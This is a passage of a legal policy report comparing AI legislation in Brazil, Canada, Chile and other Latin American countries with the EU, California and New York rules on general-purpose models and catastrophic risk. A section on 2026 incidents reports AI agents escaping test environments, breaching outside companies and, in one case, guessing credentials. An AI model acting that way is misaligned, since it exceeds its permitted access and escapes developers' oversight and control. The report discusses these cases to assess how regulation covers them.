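| By June 2024, first report | Mandatory for every system; general-purpose developers must consider reasonably expected uses | Seven requirements for every general-purpose model; cooperation with other companies; records for ten years | No condition of this kind |
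| 4 July 2024, revised report | Still mandatory | Records for five years; instructions for the whole chain | Not among the fifteen changes |
| 28 November 2024, revised report | Voluntary as a general rule | Included a separate article 31 for generative systems | Defined in the text |
| 5 December 2024, committee text, passed on 10 December | Voluntary for most systems, mandatory for general-purpose and generative ones | Seven narrower requirements; cooperation with other companies; no article 31 | Condition for the seven requirements |

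### When systemic risk entered

The first report had no tier for systemic risk. Zanatta and Rielli compared the November and December texts and listed the definition of systemic risk among the concepts Gomes kept. The definition was therefore added after the first report and no later than 28 November 2024. Gomes did not mention it among his changes on 4 July, so it came with either the 18 June report or, more probably, the November revision.

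Brazil's drafters seem to have followed a change the EU made to its AI Act. During negotiations, the EU institutions dropped the Parliament's article on foundation models and agreed instead on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. The final Act appeared in the EU's official journal in July 2024. Brazil's text defines systemic risk more loosely than the EU does.

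Gomes explained little of this in public. When he presented the revised text on 28 November, none of his fourteen numbered points, which ranged from data centres to copyright, concerned the general-purpose rules (Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), the record of that meeting). He told the committee that the bill followed the principle of regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. The general-purpose articles fit that principle badly because they apply to developers before anyone puts a system to a particular use.

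Two of the fourteen points nevertheless affected laboratories. The first made the preliminary assessment voluntary instead of mandatory, a change Gomes attributed partly to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli. Article 29 of the final text keeps the assessment mandatory for general-purpose and generative systems. A laboratory with a small chatbot would therefore have to do a preliminary assessment, while the developer of a recruitment tool would not, even though the recruitment tool is high-risk and would need an impact assessment.

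The second change was a wider research exemption, which covered the testing and development of AI models before release, except for tests in real conditions. The first report had required general-purpose developers to mitigate risks "before and throughout" development, and had exempted only work that kept a purely scientific purpose. After November, a laboratory could argue that the bill did not apply to anything it did during training, as long as the documents were ready by release.

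Data Privacy Brasil supported the November text, although it regretted the loss of protections for workers. In its statement of 3 December, *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the group said it was extremely worried by the moves of powerful parts of industry. Several senators wanted to narrow the general-purpose rules further. Gomes rejected four amendments that would have done so (163, 164, 184 and 198), on the ground that the text, with its new condition, already made clear that the measures applied to systems with systemic risk (Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), the record of 5 December).

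By contrast, Gomes accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira that extended article 30 to generative systems. He also accepted parts of two other Vieira amendments, which dealt with the technical documentation and instructions that developers must provide. He announced this on 5 December to correct the record, because he had not said in his earlier analyses that he had accepted the amendments.

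### The deleted duty on generative developers

Until 5 December the text also had an Article 31, which required developers of generative systems to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks before commercial release. Gomes told the committee that the article had linked generative AI to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Elsewhere in the bill, information integrity roughly means that people can get reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information.

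Gomes connected the deletion of Article 31 to amendment 153 by Marcos Rogério, a senator from his own Liberal Party. He accepted the amendment in part and used it to make two other changes. He removed risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for naming new high-risk uses. He also took internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list, as two other senators had asked. He said he deleted Article 31 "in the same sense", but did not make clear whether Rogério had asked for that deletion. His reason was that freedom of expression is a basic premise of a democratic society and that nobody should be able to use the bill against it.

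This is a serious objection to a duty that mentions information integrity. A developer that had to reduce risks to the accuracy of political information might make its chatbot refuse contested subjects, and a regulator might press it to favour one side. But a narrower change could have removed the references to information and kept the duty to mitigate other foreseeable risks, such as a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user. Gomes did not explain why the whole article had to be removed.

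Senators from the governing coalition defended the idea behind the article. Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party said that the issue was who produces false information, not who spreads it, and that somebody who pays an AI system for an article should get a true one. Randolfe Rodrigues, who led the government's side in Congress, said he wanted the plenary to debate amendment 153 again, together with amendment 157, the source of the new article on free expression. Rogério acknowledged that the full Senate might undo some of what he had gained. The Senate left those gains in place on 10 December, when it changed only the wording of article 44.

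The effect of the deletion depends on whether a developer finds systemic risk. If the developer finds such risk, article 30 still requires it to document its tests and the risks that remain. This is weaker than the duty in the first report, which required the developer to show that it had reduced the risks. If the developer finds no systemic risk, articles 29 to 33 no longer require it to mitigate any risks itself before release. It must still take measures against the uses that article 13 prohibits, and mark synthetic content.

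The duty to report serious incidents also survived. Gomes rejected amendment 154, on a similar subject, and kept the end of article 42's opening sentence because it dealt with serious incidents. The matching article in the first report ended by referring to serious violations of information integrity and harm to the democratic process. If he kept those words, a developer has no specific duty to prevent its system from spreading false information on a large scale but may have to report it afterwards.

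Suppose the developer of a modest office chatbot reasonably concludes that it poses no systemic risk. The developer's obligations changed considerably between versions of the bill. Under the 2023 bill, it would have listed the chatbot's intended purposes. Under the first report, it would have needed independent experts, evidence that it had reduced the risks, and a quality management system, which might have been too much for a small company. Under the November version, it would have had to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks, assuming article 31 applied even without systemic risk. The text the Senate passed requires the developer to complete a simplified self-assessment and document how it built the system.

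Gomes also added article 78, which directs the network of regulators coordinated by the ANPD to study periodically whether the law needs improvement. He did so partly in response to Senator Nelsinho Trad, who had proposed rules for "interactive" AI. Gomes first rejected the proposal and then, in December, left the subject for future studies and public hearings.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

Gomes called the Senate's vote a first step and expected the deputies to make changes. The Chamber had already approved an AI bill, Bill 21/2020, and sent it to the Senate. The bill's ten articles were mostly principles, and it left regulation to each sector's authorities. The Senate set it aside when it passed PL 2338. Deputies who prefer the earlier bill's approach could try to return to it, and the general-purpose articles would be an obvious cut.

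When Hugo Motta postponed the Chamber's vote in June 2026, he cited the Chamber's blocked agenda (Lins), as well as Aguinaldo Ribeiro's unfinished report and the need for talks with the Senate. The agenda is blocked when urgent measures pass their deadline and deputies have to vote on them first. The vote was later delayed until after the October elections.

By October, 37 bills had been attached to PL 2338. A rapporteur in the Chamber considers them together and can take provisions from any of them for a new substitute text. The substitute could add a duty on model developers that the Senate's text lacks, or a wider exemption. Until the deputies adopt another version, the Senate's wording of articles 29 to 33 is the only one that either house has passed.

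Ribeiro has publicly favoured flexible rules that regulators can update often. Keeping articles 29 to 33 is compatible with that, since they already leave much to the ANPD. Deleting them and letting the ANPD write the rules alone would be harder. Under Brazil's constitution, only a law can oblige anyone to do something, so a regulation on frontier models would need a duty in the statute to support it. Even one general sentence requiring developers to assess and reduce serious risks would give the ANPD a firmer legal basis than a list of principles.

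Because the bill started in the Senate, the senators can accept or reject the deputies' amendments but cannot write new ones. If the deputies deleted the condition of systemic risk from article 30, for example, the senators could accept the deletion or restore the condition, but they could not replace it with a compute threshold. They could bring back the deleted duty on generative developers only if the deputies put it into their version first.

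In August 2026, one Chamber committee approved PL 2668/2025, a rival bill that began in the Chamber. The bill is well behind PL 2338, which has already passed one house.

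## Whether any bill covers catastrophic harm

Neither AIDA as amended nor PL 2338 names weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of human control among the dangers that a general-purpose developer must test for. Both contain wording broad enough to cover some of these events, so an authority might be able to act once it learned of the danger. The EU, California and New York now have laws that go further, requiring at least the largest developers to look for these dangers before anyone is hurt.

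### What a duty on catastrophic risk looks like

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Under the Act, systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and includes foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. One of the Act's explanatory recitals mentions weapons, but the article on developers' duties does not. A code of practice published in July 2025 commits its signatories to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

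Goodwin (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

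SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, but it sets no safety standard of its own.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in computation.

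| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumption above 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same models as California |
| Before release | Evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish and follow a framework; publish a summary of the risk assessments with each new model | Publish and follow a framework |
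| Use inside the company | Disputed | Framework must cover it; regular summaries to the state's emergency office | Modelled on California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

### Harm to individuals in AIDA

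The November 2023 amendments did not change AIDA's 2022 definition of harm: physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Critics wanted it to include harm to groups and to democracy. This omission matters less for mass death, because each death is a physical harm to an individual.

AIDA counts only harm to an "individual", which means a human being. It uses "person" when it also means companies and other legal entities. An attack that wrecks an electricity company's turbines therefore does not count as harm under the Act unless it also injures somebody, damages their belongings or costs them money. The same is true of damage to a government network, or to a forest or river that no individual owns.

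The definition also takes no account of scale. A developer would have had to assess and mitigate "any risks of harm", so the same paragraph covers a chatbot's bad cooking advice and its help with a pathogen. Suppose that a model's wrong medical answers kill 20 people a year, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it helps somebody kill 100,000 people with a pathogen. The pathogen's expected toll is 10 deaths a year, so a developer that ranked risks by average harm would put the medical answers first. Ordinary testing would also find the wrong answers quickly, but it would probably never find the pathogen risk, which takes specialists and a deliberate search. Regulations on the assessment could have required that search, but the bill itself did not.

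In its guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recognised "societal-scale risks" from general-purpose systems. It gave the example of synthetic content that people cannot detect, with its consequences for disinformation and democratic institutions, but did not mention weapons.

The operator's duty to stop a system depends on "serious harm", which the draft leaves undefined. The department gave "death or bodily harm" as examples when it explained the matching duty for high-impact systems. On that reading, an operator that confirmed its safeguards against questions about nerve agents did not work would have had to shut down its chatbot until they did, even if nobody had yet misused it. SB 53 contains no such duty. But the Canadian operator would have had to act only if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and section 8.2 did not require it to test the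 system with questions about nerve agents.

### The minister's power and the criminal offence

Section 17 of the original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3* (2022), let the minister halt only high-impact systems, and only where there was "a serious risk of imminent harm". The amendments extended the power to general-purpose systems and changed the test to "a risk of imminent and serious harm". Requiring serious harm rather than a serious risk suits catastrophes better, since they are usually improbable.

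The word "imminent" fits these harms less well. If a chatbot can help with a biological weapon but nobody is known to be making one, a developer could argue that nothing is about to happen. The minister could answer that the danger became imminent when the chatbot went on sale without working safeguards. Either way, the minister would first have had to learn of the danger from an incident report, an audit or the press, because developers did not have to send the government their test results or the outside assessor's findings.

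Section 39 would have made it a crime to release a dangerous system. In the consolidated text that Austin and colleagues prepared, the prosecution has to prove that:

- the accused made an AI system available for use, without lawful excuse
- the accused knew that its use was likely to injure an individual seriously, in body or mind, or to do substantial damage to an individual's belongings, or was reckless about this
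- its use did cause such harm or damage

The offence is outside the part of AIDA limited to international and interprovincial trade, and executives could have gone to prison for it. It is still a poor fit for catastrophic risk. It requires harm to be "likely", and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster hardly meets that test. There is also no offence until people have been hurt, and if a terrorist used the system, the defence would argue that the terrorist, not the system, caused the deaths.

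Recklessness in Canadian criminal law means that the accused saw a risk and took it anyway, so a laboratory that tested for weapons capability, found some and released the model would be easier to convict than one that never tested. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a laboratory that did not think of the danger would still have a defence. Only a separate duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing.

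### Fundamental rights and autonomous weapons in PL 2338

Brazil's definition of systemic risk is wider than AIDA's definition of harm. It covers significant adverse effects on individual and social fundamental rights. The Brazilian constitution counts life, security and property as individual rights and health as a social right, so an epidemic or a long blackout would qualify. The effects can be collective, so nobody has to trace them to particular victims.

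The definition of systemic risk is so broad that a laboratory can find such a risk because its chatbot handles private information, then document only tests for privacy and discrimination, without ever testing whether the model can design a pathogen. Article 30 requires the laboratory to document tests for "reasonably foreseeable" risks but doesn't list any. The EU's definition is also broad, but the EU adds a compute threshold, compulsory evaluation and a code that lists the risks. The ANPD could approve a similar code, but it doesn't have to require that the code cover weapons.

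PL 2338 prohibits autonomous weapons systems, which Vilela describes as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. AIDA had no such prohibition, and it did not apply to products under the direction or control of the defence minister or of the two main intelligence agencies. The Brazilian ban would affect developers of general-purpose AI because they would have to take measures against prohibited uses. For example, a laboratory would have to try to stop customers from building targeting software on its model.

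The ban would not cover a biological weapon that a person makes with a chatbot's help and then releases. A hacking agent that chooses its own victims fits the words "select and attack" fairly well, but a court would probably take "weapons" to mean military weapons.

The ban on systems that induce people to harm their own or others' health or safety might reach further. Zanatta and Rielli give the example of an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals at home. If helping counts as inducing, the ban could also cover a chatbot that guides someone through making a nerve agent. That reading stretches the wording, because a user who already has a plan needs no inducement and a general chatbot's purpose is not to induce harm.

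The Brazilian provision closest to the three foreign laws is the duty to report serious incidents. It covers an interruption of critical infrastructure even if no individual is hurt, but it applies only after an incident has occurred.

### Four cases

The table lists separately what each text could be read to cover and what it would require the developer to look for beforehand. The entries are for cases where the law applies to the developer.

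| Case | AIDA: could the words cover it? | AIDA: what must the developer look for? | PL 2338: could the words cover it? | PL 2338: what must the developer look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes, as physical harm from a foreseeable use | Foreseeable misuse in general; no weapons test | Yes, as a threat to life and health | Foreseeable risks, if it has found systemic risk; no weapons test |
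| An agent carries out a large cyberattack | Only as far as individuals suffer | Foreseeable attacks that could harm individuals | Yes, if rights or critical infrastructure suffer | Foreseeable risks, if it has found systemic risk; no test of hacking ability |
| An agent escapes a test environment before release | Probably not | Nothing at that stage | Probably not, unless it counts as a test in real conditions | Nothing at that stage |
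| A model is used for mass fraud | Yes, as economic loss to individuals | Fraud, as a foreseeable use | Probably, through property and consumer rights | Foreseeable risks, if it has found systemic risk |

In the biological case, much depends on what a developer can foresee. A laboratory that publishes its own evaluations of biological risk cannot claim that it did not foresee the risk, but a smaller company might. Under AIDA, the company's outside assessor might have agreed, because the assessor would have checked compliance with regulations that did not have to mention pathogens.

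In a hypothetical cyberattack, an agent encrypts the servers of a private hospital chain. The chain loses $2 billion, but staff move every patient in time and nobody is hurt. California's law covers the risk of such an attack if the agent acts without meaningful human oversight, but not if a criminal supervises it throughout. AIDA's definition covers either case only if individuals lose something. Brazil's reporting duty could apply to both because the attack interrupts critical infrastructure.

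PL 2338 also classes some AI systems that manage the safety and operation of water and electricity networks as high-risk. The developer of a program that runs a power grid may therefore need a full impact assessment, while the developer of an agent that can attack the grid does not, because nobody has used the agent for a purpose on the bill's high-risk list.

AIDA covers fraud best. If a gang uses a chatbot to cheat 200,000 people of $500 each, the losses total $100 million, a tenth of California's threshold. AIDA set no minimum loss, so the developer would have had to assess this use, create safeguards against it and test them. In Brazil, the developer could treat fraud as an unexpected purpose and leave it out of the preliminary assessment. The developer would have to consider fraud later only if it had found systemic risk for another reason.

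### Agents that escaped from tests in 2026

Three incidents disclosed in 2026 began during testing rather than with a customer using a product. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google reported a similar case in September. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, a Gemini model in a cybersecurity test found information online, guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise, and entered the systems of three real companies.

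The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for AI models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

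It is uncertain whether the Act applies to the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a separate article exempts research, testing and development before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that these definitions together leave a gap. The duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents fall on a "provider", meaning somebody who places a model on the market.

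*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) defends the opposite view, that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public. The Act's recitals offer some support, since they treat a company's own model as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. Bloomberg's sources suggested another basis for applying the Act, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger where the laboratory had already released the model it was testing, because the duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout a model's life.

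Canada's drafters chose the same limit deliberately, and the department's guide gave alignment with the EU's Act as one reason. The argument that AIDA covered systems in use inside a company is much weaker for an agent still being tested than for one already doing the laboratory's everyday work. Even if that argument succeeded, AIDA's definition of harm would not have covered the breach of Hugging Face unless individuals also lost something, because the breach damaged a company. The section 39 offence would not have applied either, because the laboratory had not made the system available to anyone.

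PL 2338 exempts research, testing and development before release, but not tests in real conditions. A regulator might argue that a test moved into real conditions when the agent reached another company's servers. The EU's Act contains the same exception, but defines testing in real conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape is not a planned trial, so a Brazilian court that borrowed the EU's definition would probably still exempt a test in which the agent escaped. A laboratory that deliberately gives an agent live internet access for a test has a weaker claim to the exemption than one whose agent breaks out of a closed environment.

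The exemption also requires compliance with consumer, environmental and data protection law. If an escaped agent copied personal records from a Brazilian company, the ANPD could investigate the leak under the data protection law it already enforces, but it could do little about how the laboratory contains its agents.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups the Canadian and Brazilian proposals with the EU's AI Act as laws that treat AI as a product. This helps explain why all three have trouble with these incidents. Product safety law mainly covers what a company sells, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers may be dangerous before it is for sale.

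SB 53 applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model that will pass the threshold. If the company is also large enough, its framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months.

Even so, California might not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law is therefore better at making laboratories prepare for an escape than at ensuring they tell the state about one that hurts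 nobody.

According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let the training continue. Neither AIDA nor PL 2338 would have required a laboratory in that position to report the communications to a regulator.

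## What other Latin American laws and bills say about general-purpose models

Chile's government introduced a general AI bill in May 2024 that had no category for general-purpose or foundation models. The shorter version now in the Senate defines the "use" of AI to include development and testing, so it could cover some developers of these models. Peru has a general AI law. Colombia's government has proposed one, and Mexico and Argentina had not enacted one by the end of 2025.

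Searching these texts for terms such as "propósito general" (general purpose), "modelo fundacional" (foundation model) and "generativa" (generative) is a quick way to look for special rules on models, but it can return irrelevant matches and miss relevant rules. The presidential message that introduces Chile's bill calls AI a "tecnología de propósito general", and Peru's law uses much the same phrase in its definition of AI. In both texts, the phrase means that AI as a whole has many applications, and neither text creates a category of model. A search could also miss the role that Chile's bill gives suppliers of pre-trained models, because the bill calls them "technology providers". Even a law that never mentions models can apply to a model that somebody uses for a purpose on the law's high-risk list.

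### Chile's 2024 bill

The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) has 25 definitions, none of which covers a general-purpose system, a foundation model, generative AI or systemic risk. Its message mentions generative AI only in a summary of Chinese rules. The articles that classify systems by risk use no compute threshold.

The bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system to put it on the market or into service, whether or not users pay. A laboratory that supplies only a model could argue that it is not a provider, as it could under Brazil's original bill.

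Pre-trained models appear in article 3's definition of a "technology provider", which covers any provider involved with the deployer in supplying software, tools, models or pre-trained data. Under article 9, the operator of a high-risk system that does not comply with the rules must immediately deactivate it, withdraw it from the market or recover it. The technology provider assists "cuando sea procedente" (where appropriate).

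A laboratory could avoid even this modest duty in several ways. To be a technology provider, it must first be a provider, so the argument about models and systems applies again. It must also be involved with the *deployer*. If a firm in Santiago buys access to a laboratory's model, builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain, the chain is the deployer, and the laboratory has no dealings with it.

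If recruitment is a high-risk use, article 8 requires the Santiago firm's tool to have continuous risk management, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Data governance applies to the training of models "as far as technically possible". Like the Toronto firm under Canada's amendments, the Santiago firm would depend on the laboratory for information about that data. The ministry's summary of the later articles describes no duty on suppliers to provide this information, although Brazil's Senate-passed bill includes one.

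The laboratory would have all the duties in article 8 if its own product were high-risk, and the 2024 bill defined that category more openly than the Canadian and Brazilian texts. Article 7 made a system high-risk if it presented a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights, whether or not it was already on the market. The science ministry would then have listed the specific high-risk systems in a regulation, on the advice of a technical council, and article 7 did not limit the list to systems for a particular purpose. A minister could have argued that a general chatbot able to give expert help with a pathogen met the test, because the bill defined significant risk by how severe a harm would be as well as how likely.

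Even then, the developer would have had considerable control over its own assessment. Article 8 tied risk management to the purpose the provider declared, so a developer that declared "conversation and drafting" could have concentrated on the risks of those uses. Reasonably foreseeable misuse appeared only in the rule on human oversight.

Two other provisions favoured model developers. The bill exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider sold them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system. Open-weight models would probably have counted as such components, but some laboratories release theirs under licences that restrict their use, and those might not have qualified. The bill would also have amended copyright law to permit the statistical analysis of large volumes of works, as long as this did not disguise the exploitation of protected works.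 The ministry connected this exception to the training of AI systems. Brazil's bill, by contrast, would require commercial developers to pay for the works they train on.

### Principles and incidents

The 2024 bill does not name weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control as dangers that developers must look for. Its closest provisions are the principles in article 4, which bind "all operators", including the provider of a chatbot that falls into no risk category. People must be able to control and monitor a system adequately. Developers must minimise foreseeable harm and make systems resistant to third parties who try to alter their use for unlawful ends. That description fits attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Whoever puts a system on the market must review its long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment.

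These principles are broader than anything the Canadian amendments required of an ordinary system, but article 4 leaves the authorities to turn them into guidance for operators and prescribes no test or document.

The bill's definition of a serious incident covered near misses, because it included events that "may have had" or "may have" grave consequences, such as a death, damage to somebody's property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 13 allowed anyone who identified a serious incident to report it to the data protection agency, which would inform the operator so that it could respond. The article did not require anyone to report, even a laboratory that discovered a near miss in its own system.

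### The version in the Senate

Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed a much shorter version of the bill in late 2025. The version that reached the Senate had 18 permanent articles instead of 32, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis from the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The bill no longer included a technical council. CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that a proposal for a dedicated enforcement authority also failed to advance.

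CADE describes the bill as regulating how people use AI systems rather than the technology itself. Article 1 supports this by stating that the bill's object is to regulate uses. But article 6, which Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce, defines "use" as the development, testing and validation of AI systems, as well as their distribution, release or "any activity carried out by an operator". Under this definition, a laboratory that has built a system but not yet released it is already using it.

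This matters for the high-risk category, which covers uses of stand-alone AI systems, or of safety components, that present a significant risk to fundamental rights, "especially if these systems fail or are used improperly". A regulator could combine the two provisions to argue that developing a general-purpose system is a high-risk use if improper use of the system could help someone kill many people, since Chile's constitution protects the right to life. This argument could apply even if the laboratory never intended the system for weapons. It is weaker under the Canadian and Brazilian bills, because Canada's definition of a high-impact system depended on intended uses and Brazil's high-risk list depends on how the system is used.

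A court might well reject it. The definition still concerns systems, so the dispute about bare models remains. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports that the stricter obligations are for AI in education, employment, health and public order, and a judge would probably read the general wording in light of those fields. The high-risk category also became narrower in one respect. It now refers only to fundamental rights, while the 2024 text also listed health, safety, the environment and consumers' rights. The definition itself also doesn't require a developer to find out what its model can do.

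The same definition of use also affects what counts as an incident. The Senate's text defines an incident as the *use* of an AI system that produces one of several consequences, including damage to another's property, violation of fundamental rights and serious disruption of services on which the economy or national security depends. If use includes testing, this definition would cover an agent that escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers. Neither the Canadian nor the Brazilian text covers that case so directly. The 2024 bill's exemption for research and testing before release would complicate this reading, although it did not cover tests in real conditions and left the developer liable for any damage. But the new definition requires that the harm has happened, so it no longer covers near misses.

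The government originally proposed making training easier. The bill's new list of incidents includes breaches of copyright, so a laboratory's use of protected works could now count as an incident.

The clearest addition for generative systems is a labelling duty. CADE reports that systems producing synthetic audio, images, video or text would have to label the material or disclose that AI has altered it. Like the Brazilian rule on synthetic content, this duty applies to systems and probably not to a model that another company builds into a product.

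The maximum fine is 20,000 UTM (a Chilean unit adjusted for inflation), or roughly US$1.5 million. CNN Chile mentions no alternative based on turnover.

### A proposal to regulate how developers build models

Amunátegui and colleagues argue that the Senate's text ignores the technical reality of foundation models. They think that nobody can classify risk by function once a single model can perform so many functions. Another expert they cite told the Chamber's committee much the same about multipurpose models. Their criticism suggests that the deputies did not add a separate regime for such models, unlike the EU, which gave them a chapter in its AI Act.

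Their objection is strong against a bill that regulates each system according to its purpose, but weaker against the EU's separate rules, which are based on the model's capability. They object that the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover most new frontier models, but it is more or less meant to do that. They also write that no model had reached the threshold in 2024, which is probably wrong, since GPT-4, released in 2023, is usually estimated to have used about twice that much compute.

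They instead propose sectoral laws to govern what people use AI for, and general technical standards to govern how developers build and train models, whatever the eventual use. Priorities for the sectoral laws would include consumer protection, motor vehicles and medical devices. Developers would have to provide information, keep reasonable records, and run tests in proportion to how foreseeable a harm was. The level of care required would differ for developers, providers, integrators and users.

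The second part would apply to AI labs more directly than either version of the bill, because it places responsibility mainly on the training process. It would work through the civil courts, where someone who suffered harm would have to prove fault and causation. A developer certified as complying with an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would be legally presumed to have taken due care.

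This might work reasonably well for a rejected job applicant who can afford to sue, but it offers much less protection against catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can meet it without showing that a particular model is safe. A laboratory could obtain the certificate, release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and begin the trial with the presumption in its favour. The victims' claims could also exceed what the laboratory could pay. The authors do not seem to have had such cases in mind. Elsewhere they endorse the view that the models themselves are not dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with standards that apply to a model before anyone uses it.

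### The government's planned substitute

President José Antonio Kast's government wants to replace the bill it inherited from Gabriel Boric. In August 2026 the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous", and the government promised to replace it completely, looking to the United States and Singapore (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). By October she was preparing a more flexible version without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She wanted it to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels".

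Removing the categories would remove the main way the current text could apply to a general-purpose model. The high-risk rules would bind a laboratory that sold its chatbot for recruitment, and the wider argument about improper use also rests on them. Amunátegui and colleagues, who also want to abolish the categories, propose putting duties on developers instead. A substitute could do something similar, but Lincolao's reported remarks do not point in that direction.

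The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the substitute, but it had not arrived by November, when the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general. That made the bill ready for the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and CNN Chile expected the ministry to present its proposal by then.

### Colombia, Peru, Mexico and Argentina

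Colombia's science minister filed a first government bill on 7 May 2025, according to Senado de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley N° 442*. A second bill followed, numbered 43 in the Senate and 324 in the House. Its title adds "competitive and innovative" to the first bill's ethical and responsible development. The Senate's sixth committee received it on 14 August and appointed Senator Pedro Hernando Flórez Porras as rapporteur on 2 September (Senado de Colombia (2025)). The report for its first debate, Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 43* (2025), appeared in December. Colombia's constitution lets a bill continue into a second annual session only if it has had its first debate, so this bill can continue only if the committee voted on it by 20 June 2026.

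Peru's Law 31814, a short statute from July 2023, promotes AI and sets out principles. The government approved the detailed regulation in September 2025. It prohibits some uses and classifies others as high-risk, including credit assessment and the selection of job applicants. A bank in Lima that used the credit tool from the background example would have a high-risk system, regardless of which laboratory trained the underlying model. One prohibition concerns autonomous lethal capability in civilian settings but, like Brazil's ban on autonomous weapons, does not cover a person who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help.

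Legislators in Mexico and Argentina have filed many separate AI bills. Some of the Mexican proposals would first amend the constitution to give the federal Congress an express power to legislate on AI. Any wording about foundation models in one of these bills would be a poor guide to what a future law will contain.

The last column of the table gives one route for each country and does not exclude others.

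| Country | Latest general text | Status | How duties could reach a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Bill passed by the Chamber of Deputies in late 2025 | Approved in general by a Senate committee in November 2026; government substitute planned | As part of a system whose use, including its development, puts fundamental rights at significant risk; labelling of synthetic content |
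| Colombia | Bill 43/2025 (Senate), 324/2025 (House) | Report for first debate published in December 2025 | Through the level of risk of the system that contains the model |
| Peru | Law 31814 of 2023 and its 2025 regulation | Enacted | Through a prohibited or high-risk use |
| Mexico | Separate bills and proposed constitutional amendments | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Only through other laws, such as those on data protection and consumers |
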